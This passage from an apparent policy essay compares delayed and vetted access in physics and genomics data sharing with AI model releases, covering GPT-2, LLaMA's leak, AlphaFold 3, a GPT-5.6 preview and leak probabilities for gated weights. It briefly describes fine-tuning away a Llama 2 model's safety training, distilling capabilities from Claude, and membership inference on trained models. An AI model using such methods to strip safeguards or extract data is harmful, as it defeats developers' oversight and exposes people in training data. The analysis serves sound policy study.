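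LHCb's complete release of its Run 1 data took up about 800 terabytes. Releasing Run 2 the same way would have taken roughly 10 petabytes, which CERN could not provide. Since 22 February 2026, outsiders have instead used a website to describe the collisions and measurements they want. LHCb runs the job on its own computing network and returns a much smaller file. *Open Science with the LHCb Ntupling Service* (Aidala, Buchar et al., 2026) reports about 100 requests in the first six months, with an average output of about 100 gigabytes. The LHCb team reviews each request by hand, mainly to catch faulty or malicious settings before they reach the network. Outsiders can now request data from a collection of more than 4 petabytes, but they cannot download all of it.

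At the end of 2025 the four experiments had about 6.4 petabytes on CERN's public portal, compared with the 9.7 they had planned. LHCb's change of method more than accounts for the gap. CERN has started moving files to tape, which costs about a third as much as disk, but users may have to wait days or weeks for them. CERN's original promise of storage covered five years and has run out. Bellis and colleagues say talks about the next five are continuing.

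### What outsiders did with the data

Physicists outside CMS have used its open data in about 100 publications, up from roughly 30 articles in mid-2021. That is modest next to CMS's own output, which reached 1,000 submitted papers in 2020. Many of the outside publications study jets, the sprays of particles that fly out of a collision, or machine learning methods that need realistic data. Some of these studies might never have happened without the open data, because members of a collaboration have limited time for old data once new data arrive.

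The 2017 jet study gives the most detailed account of the work. The group started with 20 million recorded collisions. Only 16 million passed CMS's quality checks, and fewer than a million were left after the group kept only those the detector recorded reliably. The CMS software took around ten minutes to load each time the group tested a change. The instructions were scattered over web pages, lecture slides and theses, and some were behind a CERN login. The group had no worked examples of a realistic analysis to compare with its own.

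The worst gap was that CMS had released no simulated collisions with the 2010 data, so the group could not estimate how much the detector had distorted their measurements. Their results agreed well with theory, but they admitted they could not say whether the agreement was "robust or merely accidental". They finished with generous help from friends inside CMS and ATLAS, which an outsider without such friends would not have had.

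CMS has fixed much of this. It included simulations in its 2016 release, later wrote a central guide, and has run workshops since 2020. Its newest format cuts file sizes by about 95 per cent and works with ordinary data analysis tools. Some studies still can't be done with the released data. *Reinterpretation and preservation of data and analyses in HEP* (2025) notes that the files typically lack the detail needed for complex searches for long-lived particles, which travel some way through the detector before they decay.

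Collision data stays useful for decades. Physicists recently applied modern machine learning to data recorded in 1994 by ALEPH, another experiment at CERN's previous collider, and identified types of jet far better than was previously possible. This lasting usefulness is a large part of why a delay of five or ten years is tolerable in particle physics.

### Gravitational-wave alerts

The detectors of LIGO in the United States and Virgo in Italy pick up gravitational waves from merging black holes or neutron stars. Merging neutron stars can also give off light, which fades in days. Astronomers who want to see it have to point a telescope at the right part of the sky within hours, so they need to hear about the signal almost at once and could not use an alert delayed by five years.

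LIGO and Virgo at first shared their alerts only with partners. In December 2013, before they had detected anything, their *Open call for partnership for the EM identification and follow-up* (2013) invited groups of astronomers to sign agreements under which they would receive the alerts and have to share information with one another. The arrangement lasted through the first two observing runs. It worked well for its biggest event, in August 2017, when the detectors picked up a merger of two neutron stars and dozens of observatories saw the light from it.

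In 2019, LIGO and Virgo made their alerts public for the third run, so that astronomers could find the source of a signal faster and the whole scientific community could make use of it. *Public Alerts* (2019) told astronomers that the preliminary alert would go out with no human check. This speed led to false alarms, and the collaborations later retracted nearly a third of the alerts from that run. But a false alarm only wastes some telescope time, while astronomers can't go back and observe a merger they missed.

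The collaborations tell everyone within minutes that something has happened, but they release the full detector recordings in batches, after months of checking. *Open Data from LIGO, Virgo, and KAGRA*, dated 27 May 2026, describes the latest batch, which also covers the Japanese detector KAGRA. That batch runs to the end of the second part of the fourth observing run, in January 2025, about 16 months before the paper. The delay gives members time to analyse the recordings.

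### Exclusive periods at the Hubble and Webb telescopes

Space telescopes have a shorter and simpler embargo. An astronomer proposes a target, a committee picks the best proposals, and the winning team gets the data to itself for a fixed time before it goes into a public archive. During the embargo, other astronomers can still look up what the telescope observed and when.

The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) runs science operations for both the Hubble and James Webb telescopes. Hubble's exclusive period is normally six months, according to STScI's *HST Data Rights and Duplications*. Teams can ask for less or give it up, and large programmes get none by default. Webb's exclusive period has usually been a year. STScI sets the length in each annual call for proposals, and its director can extend the period for a particular observation if the team makes a good scientific case.

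Around 2022 NASA considered ending Webb's exclusive period, because taxpayers had paid for the $10 billion telescope and the US government wanted publicly funded research to be open sooner. An astronomer writing in Scientific American called the plan "highly problematic", and opponents worried that an astronomer with a heavy teaching load would win telescope time for an idea and then see a large, well-staffed group publish first. MalariaGEN's organisers had feared the same thing for researchers in poorer countries. NASA also had written agreements with the European and Canadian space agencies that specified a one-year period, so it could not simply drop the rule. The exclusive period is still in place.

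*The Impact of the MAST Data Archive* (2025) counts more than 37,000 papers that made scientific use of data from STScI's archive, which covers many missions. Within a decade of Hubble's launch, astronomers using archived observations were publishing more papers a year than the teams that had requested those observations, and they now publish over three times as many as those teams.

These figures show that releasing the data was worthwhile, but they are little help in choosing the length of the delay. Archival papers would probably have overtaken the others under a six-month or two-year rule, because the archive grows every year and the number of new observations does not. Nobody seems to have measured how many papers Hubble gained or lost when the delay changed.

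### Staged and delayed release of AI models

AI developers have also tried delaying releases. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam, so it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. It released the version with 355 million weights in May, the one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

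OpenAI used the nine months to watch for misuse and to have outside researchers study the model. Researchers at Cornell University found that people rated text from the full model as only slightly more credible than text from the next-smaller version. In November, OpenAI wrote in *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then the delay no longer protected anyone, because in August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing.

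Staged release was still a sensible experiment, because each version gave OpenAI some evidence about the next before the company did anything irreversible. But GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, so the episode cannot show whether OpenAI would have noticed a real danger in time. Developers may also learn little about a large model from smaller versions if some abilities appear only at the larger size.

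xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has come closer to the physicists' approach by releasing older models after it has replaced them. It published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024, about four months after launching the model. In February 2025 Musk said that xAI would open each version once the next was fully out, and that Grok 2 would follow when Grok 3 was stable, probably within a few months. The weights came out that August, six months after the promise and a year after Grok 2's launch. Musk then said that Grok 3 would be open in about another six months, when it too would be a year old. These dates were announcements by one man, and no funder or partner could hold the company to them.

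AI developers have not matched the physicists' promise to release everything when an experiment closes. Anthropic came closest in November 2025, when it committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but it did not promise to publish them.

### How far the frontier moves during a delay

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures their progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, dividing the length of a delay by 3.6 months gives roughly the number of doublings during it.

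| Delay | Doublings | Time horizon of the newest models compared with the delayed one |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | About 3 times as long |
| 1 year | 3.3 | About 10 times as long |
| 5 years | 16.7 | About 100,000 times as long |

The last row is not a forecast. It would require models to go from tasks that take a person an hour to tasks that take fifty working years, and the trend may well slow long before that. The row does show that a five-year delay, which is reasonable for collision data, has no sensible equivalent for models. The LHC's collision energy rose from 7 to 13.6 trillion electronvolts between 2010 and 2022, less than one doubling in twelve years, so five-year-old collision data is much closer to current data than a five-year-old model is to current models. Old weights still have some uses, and people who study how language models work internally were still experimenting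 on GPT-2 years after its release.

A one-year delay is more realistic, and it works well for companies, which worry about losing revenue as scientists worry about losing credit. xAI was already selling Grok 3 when it released Grok 2's weights, so it lost little revenue. A delay also gives a developer time to test a model, as it gives physicists time to calibrate a detector, though a few months may be enough for testing.

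Delay does much less to reduce danger, because a rival may release a similar model first. If a developer schedules the release of its weights for one year after launch, and a rival publishes a model with similar hacking skills within AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months, the rest of the delay protects only the developer's own copy. Extending the delay to five years would add no protection against those skills.

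A delay can do slightly more than that. Two models with the same average score may differ in the one skill that matters, so a rival's model may not be a full substitute for the one held back. Delaying release probably also slows everyone else down a little, because if a leading developer published its weights at once, its rivals could build on them and reach the next level sooner.

A delay would be more effective if all developers near the frontier adopted the same one. The LHC experiments agreed on a common policy, but they share a collider and a host laboratory, and none could make another's data worthless by publishing first. American and Chinese AI companies have no shared host, and each gains users by releasing before the others.

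Developers could also copy LIGO and Virgo, which release alerts before data, by quickly announcing what a new model can do and withholding its weights for longer. The details would need more care than a gravitational-wave alert, because a public list of the software flaws a model has found would help attackers as well as the people trying to fix them. Developers would have to give those details to the affected software makers first, which is closer to the private agreements that LIGO and Virgo gave up.

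If AI developers adopt schedules, they will have less excuse than the physicists for missing them, because models take up much less space. CERN's portal could hold nearly 8,000 models the size of Llama 3.1 405B in the space its LHC data occupy. Delays would also harm users far more. CMS released its 2016 collision data about two years late, and the data were still good. At the current pace, the length of the tasks that the newest models can handle would double almost seven times during a two-year delay, reaching about 100 times what it was when the late model was due.

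## Vetted access for approved users

Physicists and astronomers argue about when to publish their data, but they mostly accept that they will eventually publish it. A person's genome stays sensitive for life, so nobody can set a date for making it public. Genomics funders therefore share much of their human data through controlled access. Researchers apply, a data access committee approves or refuses them, and those approved sign an agreement before they receive the data. AI developers have tried similar arrangements for weights and for models that run only on the developers' own computers.

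### An application to dbGaP

NIH's database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP) stores people's genetic data together with facts about their health, such as blood pressure or a diagnosis of diabetes. To request data, a researcher needs a permanent job at roughly the level of a professor or a senior researcher who supervises staff, according to NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*. PhD students and postdoctoral researchers can work on the data under that researcher's supervision, but they can't request it themselves.

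She starts by choosing datasets. NIH groups each study's participants by what they consented to, so one group may have allowed any health research and another only research on heart disease. NCBI's *GaP FAQ Archive* (2009), a guide from the NIH centre that runs the database, describes the application form screen by screen. She describes her project in at most 2,000 characters and adds a shorter summary for the public. She also names her collaborators and a senior IT official who can vouch for the university's computer security. If NIH approves the project, it posts her name, her university and both descriptions on the dbGaP website.

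The form then goes to her university's signing official, who can legally bind the university. Under the NIH agreement they both accept, nobody may try to identify participants or pass the data to outsiders, and the university must report any breach within 24 hours.

After the official signs, the request goes to the dataset's data access committee, which consists of federal employees. The committee compares the project with what the participants consented to. It can also ask questions if the research might harm or stigmatise a group. Many requests are rejected for mundane reasons, such as an inadequate letter from an ethics board or an applicant who listed herself as her own IT director. The committee knows little about the researcher beyond what her university has certified, so NIH mostly vets the project and relies on the university to vet the person.

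Approval lasts a year. Before it runs out, she must either close the project or renew it with a report on her progress, publications and any security problems. If she closes it, the university destroys its copies of the data, except encrypted ones it needs to support published results, and the signing official confirms this. If she moves to another university, she must close the project and reapply from there. A researcher who neither renews nor closes a project can lose access to all dbGaP data.

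NIH (2026) estimates that an application takes the researcher 45 minutes and the signing official 30. A renewal or closure takes about half an hour of their combined time. These estimates come from simulations and cover only the forms, not ethics approval or the work of meeting NIH's stricter computer security standard. NIH introduced that standard in January 2025, according to COGR (2024), an association of research universities.

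### Approval rates and waiting times

About 1,120 researchers a year apply to dbGaP, and they make about 4,430 requests in total because each project usually needs several datasets. Running the database costs NIH about $7.5 million a year, including the computers.

An undated NIH overview from the database's early years counted 30,374 requests since 2007, from 3,597 researchers in 41 countries. NIH had approved 20,272 of the requests, or two thirds. That probably understates how many researchers eventually got their data, because applicants can correct and resubmit rejected requests. *Maximizing the Utility of Alzheimer's Disease Trial Data* describes another data-sharing programme, which approved 1,382 of 1,506 requests, or 92 per cent, and accepted applications from the public as well as professional scientists.

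Neither rate counts the people who never applied or were not allowed to. In April 2025 NIH barred institutions in "countries of concern", including China and Russia, from its controlled data (NIH, 2025). The Alzheimer's programme gives some idea of how much research such a ban could shut out. Researchers in China made 210 of its approved requests, more than those in any other country except the United States.

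The committees themselves are fairly quick. Their reviews took two weeks on average in 2017, but speeds varied widely between committees. One researcher complained in NIH's *dbGaP Public Comments Data Submission Access Management* that some committees decided within three working days, while the National Cancer Institute's took two months, even for renewals.

Researchers wait much longer than two weeks in total. Among the 80 dbGaP users in *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing*, only three in eight received first data within three months of starting an application. Another three in eight took three to four months. People who had applied before were no faster. Signing officials and ethics boards probably account for much of the extra time. Universities also treated the same kind of request very differently. Sixteen per cent of the users went through a full ethics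 review, while 35 per cent needed no approval or had the requirement waived.

Committees outside NIH vary just as much. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, a global survey of committee members, found that 37 per cent of committees sent every request to the full membership, while 11 per cent let one person handle each one. Two fifths required a unanimous decision and another two fifths a majority vote. Most received fewer than ten requests a month, but 17 per cent received more than a hundred. This work was not in the job description of 71 per cent of the members.

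### A single office, permission codes and researcher passports

Each NIH committee handles only some of the datasets. NIH's *Data Access Request (DAR) Approvals and Disapprovals by Data Access Committee (DAC)* explains that some committees serve a single institute and others a group of institutes with similar interests. A researcher who wants to combine data from several institutes may therefore need approval from several committees. The International Cancer Genome Consortium, whose members were spread over many countries, instead set up a single Data Access Compliance Office. One approval from this office covered the controlled data of nearly all member projects. The main exception was the large American project, which kept its data in dbGaP.

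The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international standards group, has tried to make access decisions more uniform. It publishes a list of permission codes, called the Data Use Ontology, that data holders can attach to their datasets. One code permits any research, another only health research, and another only research on a named disease. Further codes add conditions, such as ethics approval, non-commercial use or a publication moratorium. Stark, Glazer and colleagues point out in *A call to action to scale up research and clinical genomic data* that computers can read these codes, so some of the checking can be automatic. A person still has to decide unclear cases, such as whether a study of alcohol and blood pressure counts as heart research.

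The Alliance has also designed a researcher passport, a set of signed digital statements about a person. A university can certify that a researcher works there, and a committee can certify that it has approved her to use a dataset. Any database operator who trusts the university and the committee can then give her access without repeating their checks.

NIH's own All of Us programme, which collects health and genetic data from volunteers across the United States, uses a version of this idea. According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), All of Us approves each researcher once, whereas dbGaP reviews every request. The researcher's institution signs a contract taking responsibility for her, and 1,038 institutions had done so by December 2024. She takes training, passes an exam and accepts a code of conduct. She can then start new studies without further approval,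 as long as she posts a public description of each one. All of Us also keeps its more sensitive data, including whole genomes, in the upper of two access tiers.

For dangerous AI models, vetting the person makes more sense than vetting the project. A dbGaP committee can compare a project with a consent form, but a model that can be used for hacking has no equivalent document. A criminal can also write a convincing research proposal more easily than he can fake a long-standing job at a university that has signed a contract.

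### From downloads to hosted access

An approved dbGaP user traditionally downloads a copy of the data. NIH then depends on the user and their university to protect and eventually delete it. Several large programmes have stopped sending out copies for this reason, and because the files are now too big for many universities to store.

UK Biobank is the best-known example. It recruited half a million British volunteers aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010, and has since collected their genomes, body scans and medical records. For years it sent data to approved researchers. In 2021 it opened a cloud platform where they could analyse the data without downloading them, and it later made the platform compulsory. Stark and colleagues, some of whom work for UK Biobank, call this "data visiting". Researchers bring their software to the data and take away results, with restrictions on what they can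 export.

Hosted access lets scientists without large computers analyse large datasets. But a university that owns a computing cluster can't use it for the analysis, so its researchers have to pay the platform for computing and storage. These charges come on top of UK Biobank's access fee, which in the platform's early years ranged from £3,000 to £9,000 for three years of access, with discounts for students and poorer countries.

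Combining data from several programmes is also harder when none of them lets its data leave. In a trial study of the genetics of blood fats, scientists analysed the UK Biobank and All of Us data separately and merged the results, then compared them with an analysis of the pooled data. The results agreed closely overall, but the two methods differed in how many significant genetic variants they found and in which ancestry groups. Cost and complexity also grew with each added dataset. Some searches still work well across separate platforms. After researchers at Genomics England suspected that changes in a gene called RNU4-2 cause intellectual disability, they and others quickly found more than a hundred affected people by searching American, Australian and European collections.

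All of Us applies its export rule to AI models too, so it already treats weights as a kind of controlled data. Researchers can train a model on the data inside the platform, but they can't take the trained model out, because the programme worries about losing control of the data. Models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, so a copy of the weights could reveal something about the volunteers.

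### LLaMA and the one-week gate

Meta's first LLaMA models are the standard example of gated weights, which people can download only after applying or accepting terms. Meta announced four models on 24 February 2023, the largest with 65 billion weights. It offered the weights for non-commercial research and said it would consider applicants from universities, governments, civil society and industrial laboratories case by case. Applicants filled in a short online form. Nobody had to countersign it, whereas a university official must countersign an application to dbGaP.

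About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and anyone could download them through a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take down copies and links, but by then the files were on computers all over the world. Within days a Bulgarian programmer, Georgi Gerganov, had the smallest model running on a laptop. In mid-March a Stanford University group turned the same model into a reasonable chatbot for less than $600.

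Meta kept accepting applications and by July had received more than 100,000, over 50 times dbGaP's monthly rate and too many for any committee to study individually. From March onwards, the application process burdened only the people honest enough to use it. In July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, to almost anyone who accepted its terms, including businesses.

The leak caused no known disaster and led to much useful work on small models. But LLaMA was weaker than the best closed models of the time, so the marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds to what existing tools already allow, was probably small. The episode is good evidence that loose access controls fail quickly, but poor evidence about what would happen if a far more capable model leaked.

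### AlphaFold 3 and its open equivalents

Google DeepMind restricted access to AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins and how they bind to DNA, drugs and other molecules. *Nature* published the paper in May 2024 without the model's code. Scientists could instead use a free website, but it limited daily predictions and offered only a short list of small molecules, so chemists could not test new drug candidates there. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest, and DeepMind promised to release the code for academic use within six months.

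DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code and weights on 11 November 2024. Anyone could download the code, but only academics could request the weights, through a form and for non-commercial work. DeepMind aimed to answer within two or three working days and kept "sole discretion" over the decision. Unlike NIH, it has not published approval rates, so outsiders can't tell how strictly it screened requests.

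By then other groups had used the published paper to build similar models. Chai Discovery, an American start-up, released Chai-1 in September, two months before the AlphaFold 3 weights came out. Later in November, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, with weights and training code that anyone, including drug companies, could use. Boltz-1's accuracy was close to AlphaFold 3's.

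Requesting access from DeepMind was therefore never the only way to get this capability. DeepMind's restrictions may still have served its interests, since its sister firm Isomorphic Labs uses the technology to develop drugs, but they could do little to prevent misuse once equivalent models were public.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 shows how vetting works when the developer keeps the weights. On 26 June 2026, the company opened its three new models, Sol, Terra and Luna, to a small group of customers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the US government had asked for a limited preview first. Officials were worried about Sol's hacking abilities, although OpenAI judged that Sol was below its own "critical" level.

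Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that about 20 companies took part and that the government approved each of them. OpenAI put it more mildly, writing that it had "shared" their participation with the government. TechSpot reported that the selection criteria were unclear, and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes that OpenAI did not name the companies or say what kinds of organisation they were. dbGaP is much more open, publishing the name and purpose of every approved user and giving rejected applicants a written reason and the chance to reapply.

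The customers used the models on OpenAI's systems, where the company could monitor their activity. It had trained the models to refuse prohibited hacking requests. Separate software checked each answer as the model produced it, and could pause a suspicious one while a larger model reviewed the conversation. If OpenAI saw suspicious activity, it could also look through the customer's other conversations and suspend or ban the account. Organisations that passed further vetting could get versions with fewer safeguards, since people who defend computer systems often need answers that would also help an attacker.

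The preview lasted 13 days. CAISI, the government's testing centre, ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made many changes during the talks (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials*, 2026). On 9 July OpenAI released the models to the public.

It is unclear who made the decision. The day before the launch, Axios cited a source who said the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official denied that any permission was "required or granted" and said the timing was up to the companies. OpenAI had already written that this kind of process should not become the default, partly because it kept the models from people who defend computer systems. That complaint was fair, since the preview included only about 20 companies.

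Still, the preview gave the government and OpenAI control that they could not have had over released weights, even by vetting who could download them. OpenAI could start with 20 customers, study how they used the models, adjust the safeguards for all of them at once and then give everyone else access. If the tests had gone badly, it could have shut the preview down.

### What one leaked copy does

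In one case described in NIH (2018), NIH discovered that a dataset was faulty after 64 approved users had downloaded it. NIH asked all 64 to destroy their copies and any analyses based on them, and confirmed that they had. It could do this because it knew who the users were, and each belonged to an institution that wanted to keep its access. The users also had little reason to keep a faulty dataset when NIH was about to post a corrected one. NIH probably had to take their word for the deletion, since it could not inspect every backup drive.

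Violations also seem rare. By July 2018, NIH had found 38 among 42,292 approved requests, or about 0.1 per cent, according to its *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*. Others may have gone unnoticed or unreported.

A rate like that is tolerable for genomic data because most violations affect one dataset and a few people. Even a public leak, which would be as permanent as a leak of weights, would mainly harm the people in the dataset and their relatives. Any criminal with enough computing power could use a leaked hacking model, and punishing the leaker would not prevent that.

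The number of approved users therefore matters much more for weights. If each user independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak among n users is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The 1 in 1,000 figure is NIH's violation rate, used here only as an illustration because a violation can be much milder than a leak.

| Approved users | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2% |
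| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

The real odds could be worse, because criminals and foreign governments have strong reasons to steal a frontier model and would look for the approved user with the weakest security. A developer could give each user a slightly different copy to trace a leak to its source. That might make users more careful, but the developer still could not take back leaked weights.

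Unlike a genome, though, a model's weights need protection only until someone publishes an equally dangerous model. For hacking skills, that may take only the four to seven months that AISI estimated. Twenty well-guarded partners might keep the weights secret for that long, but thousands of users given access through an online form, as with LLaMA, almost certainly would not.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a similar system run by regulators. They would leave weak models open, allow gated downloads of some mid-level models, and keep frontier models on hosted systems for vetted organisations. They propose this mainly because a host loses control of any copy that someone downloads. The middle tier is the plan's weak point, because LLaMA's history suggests that if a gated model has many users, regulators should assume that anyone will soon be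 able to get it.

People with hosted access to a model can still copy some of its abilities without having the weights, by using its answers to train another model. This method is called distillation. In June 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using it to extract capabilities from Claude models. But distillation takes many requests, which the host has a chance to notice and block.

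### Which research needs the weights

Most users of a model, including many researchers, only need its answers. Through hosted access, they can measure how often it makes mistakes, test whether it refuses harmful requests or use it to look for flaws in software. Other research requires seeing inside the model, changing it or keeping a copy.

| Research | Access it needs |
|---|---|
| Measuring a model's accuracy, biases or refusals | Ordinary hosted access |
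| Using a model to find software flaws or analyse public data | Ordinary hosted access |
| Studying the calculations inside a model | Weights, or a host that lets researchers see the internal values |
| Testing whether further training removes the safeguards | Weights, or a hosted fine-tuning service |
| Compressing a model or adapting it to new hardware | Weights |
| Analysing records that may not leave a hospital | Weights, on the hospital's computers |
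| Repeating an experiment on the same model years later | Weights, or a host that promises to keep the model running |

Toh and Jain cite one group that undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for less than $200. Before they publish, developers of open models need to know how easily their safeguards can be removed, and letting outsiders try is the least expensive way to find out. Another group did something similar to a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service, where the developer could detect the attempt and cut off the account.

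Some of the work that now requires a copy of the weights could be done on better hosted systems. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research service funded by the National Science Foundation, already runs large open-weight models for scientists who can't afford the chips. The scientists send it short programs that read or change the values inside a model as it runs. A developer could offer the same for a closed model, much as UK Biobank lets researchers work on genomes they can't download. The developer would have to restrict what researchers could export, because someone who copied out enough internal values might be able to reconstruct part of the model.

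The developer would also decide who may study its own product, and it could watch them do it. A company might turn away a researcher who had embarrassed it before, or fix only the problems it saw her testing for. In dbGaP, committees of federal employees decide who gets access, rather than the scientists who produced the data. According to the National Academies, researchers disliked being shut out of these committees, but a similar separation would suit AI, where the company that holds the model has the most to lose from a critical study.

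## Withdrawing access after release

In January 2008 NIH began posting summary statistics from genetic studies on a public website, where anyone could download them without applying. Eight months later it took them down, because a team in Arizona had found a way to tell from such statistics whether a particular person had taken part in a study.

### How a table of averages can identify someone

NIH had two levels of access for data from genome-wide association studies. Researchers had to apply to dbGaP for individual people's records, but summaries of whole groups were open to all. According to NIH's *Modifications to Genome-Wide Association Studies (GWAS) Data Access* (2008), the open level included how common each genetic variant was among people with and without a disease. These averages seemed safe to share because they did not appear to reveal any one person's data.

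*Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) describes a forensic method for detecting whether a given person's DNA is present in a sample that mixes the DNA of many people. In laboratory tests, the method detected people who had contributed less than 0.1 per cent of the mixture. The same arithmetic works on a published table of genetic averages, because the averages also combine data from many people's DNA.

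A hypothetical study has 1,000 patients. Everyone carries two copies of the genome, so the study covers 2,000 copies. At one position, 40 per cent of copies in the general population have the letter A, and a woman called Alice has an A on both of hers. The variant is unrelated to the disease being studied. If Alice is not in the study, the expected share of A among the patients is 40 per cent. If she is in it, two of the 2,000 copies are certain to be A, and the expected share is 40.06 per cent.

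Nobody could spot that difference in a single variant, because chance alone typically moves the share by about 1.1 percentage points. But a study may publish hundreds of thousands of variants, and Alice's presence pulls each of them slightly towards her own DNA. Chance pushes some towards her and some away, so it mostly cancels out. For each variant, Homer and colleagues calculated

D = |Y − P| − |Y − M|

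where Y is the share of A in the person's own DNA (0, ½ or 1), P is the share in the general population and M is the share in the study. D is positive when the person is closer to the study than to the population. In the example, Alice's presence adds 0.06 percentage points to D on average. Over 10,000 independent variants like this one, chance moves the average D by only about 0.011 points, so her contribution is more than five times the noise.

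The method is harder to apply to real data, because neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together and so are not independent evidence, and a comparison group with the wrong ancestry can produce false matches. An attacker also needs Alice's detailed genetic profile from another source. But anyone who had it and matched it to the patient group would learn that Alice had the disease, which her DNA alone usually would not reveal. The method might also show that one of her relatives had taken part.

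### The 2008 removal and the 2018 reopening

The team warned NIH about a month before publishing its paper. On 25 August 2008, four days before publication, NIH removed the files from the public parts of dbGaP and a cancer database. The files covered more than 60,000 patients, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DNA profiles blocked from public access*. NIH (2008) moved the data to controlled access, so researchers could still apply for them. The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium and the Broad Institute, an American genomics centre, restricted similar data.

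Elizabeth Nabel, who led NIH's oversight of genetic data, told the newspaper that a privacy violation was possible but unlikely, and that NIH wanted to err on the side of caution. Open Access News (2008) quoted a *Nature News* report that scientists in the field considered the removals premature and expected them to slow research.

By then, 140 people or institutions had downloaded the files, and NIH had no way to get them back. The downloaders had used an open website and signed no agreement, unlike the 64 dbGaP users who later destroyed a faulty dataset at NIH's request. Similar statistics were also in journal articles, conference slides and other groups' databases, which NIH did not control.

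NIH's *Access to Genomic Summary Results* acknowledges that researchers kept publishing summary results throughout the closure, because readers need them to judge a study's conclusions. Other groups also built popular public databases of variant frequencies. Doctors use these to interpret a patient's DNA, since a variant that many healthy people carry is unlikely to cause a rare disease.

NIH loosened its rules in steps. NIH's *Compilation of Aggregate Genomic Data* describes how the agency combined summary data from many studies into a single collection, still under controlled access, so that researchers didn't have to request each study separately. In November 2018, NIH made most summary results public again because it had decided that the risk to participants was low and the scientific benefit large. Institutions can still mark a study as sensitive, for example because it covers a small,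 isolated community or a stigmatised condition, and NIH keeps those results under controlled access.

Homer's method still worked when NIH reopened the data in 2018. NIH did so because it had come to consider an attack unlikely, and because restricting its own copies achieved little while so many similar statistics were public. A developer that withdraws a model when rivals offer equally capable ones is in much the same position.

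NIH moved further in this direction with a December 2025 draft policy, which suggests that summary results typically need no access controls (NIH, 2025). The draft also asks institutions to assess the risk of human data they have already shared, but does not require them to restrict access to those data.

### NIH's rule on trained models

NIH has been stricter about AI. In *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (March 2025), it regards a generative model's parameters (its weights) as "Data Derivatives" if the model was trained on controlled genomic data. Approved users may still train such models with NIH's permission, but they may share them only with collaborators who are also approved users. They must delete the weights when the project closes, though they can ask to renew it. They also may not paste controlled data into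 a public chatbot.

NIH explained its reasons two months later in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025). The worry was that someone could extract memorised records from the weights, as with All of Us's ban on taking out trained models. An attacker might also test whether the training data included a particular person, because models often assign a higher probability to examples they have trained on. This is called a membership inference attack, and Homer and colleagues did much the same with a table of frequencies.

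Model weights and frequency tables both summarize many people's data, and both look anonymous. NIH learned in 2008 that people can still be identified from a summary, and this time it acted before researchers had published many such models.

But the rule treats a model that has memorised thousands of genomes the same as one that has memorised none, and it gives researchers no test for showing that their model is safe to share. It also makes published work harder to check, because other scientists cannot examine a model that its makers had to delete.

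NIH called the ban a temporary pause and asked for advice on preventing leaks, with a deadline of July 2025. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to mid-November 2026, lists no later guidance on these models and describes the December 2025 draft as still under consideration. The pause therefore still seems to be in force after 20 months.

NIH already allows one alternative to sharing a tool built from controlled data, which is to let scientists use it through a server. Scientists often measure only some of a person's genetic variants and estimate the rest by comparing them with a large collection of genomes, a process called imputation. They can upload their data to an approved server, which returns the estimates without releasing the collection. In the draft policy, NIH considers letting approved users run such servers if a federal agency operates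 or funds them and the operators guard against known attacks. Trained models could also be kept on a server for scientists to use without receiving the weights, but the operators would have to watch for people trying to extract training data through their queries.

### Cutting off whole countries

Sometimes a data holder withdraws access because of where its users are, without finding anything new about the data. On 4 April 2025, two days after announcing the ban, NIH barred users in "countries of concern" from databases on subjects including cancer, Alzheimer's disease, mental health and adolescent brain development, according to Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) lists the countries as China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The ban also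 ended projects that NIH had already approved. The security standards that NIH issued that September took effect in stages up to February 2026.

NIH could stop new downloads immediately, but it had much less power over copies already in those countries. Once NIH has banned a whole country, it can no longer get universities there to delete data by threatening to cut off their access.

### UK Biobank's platform and its old copies

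UK Biobank had moved researchers onto its own cloud platform so that it would no longer have to send out copies of its data, but in April 2026 it discovered that copies were still getting out.

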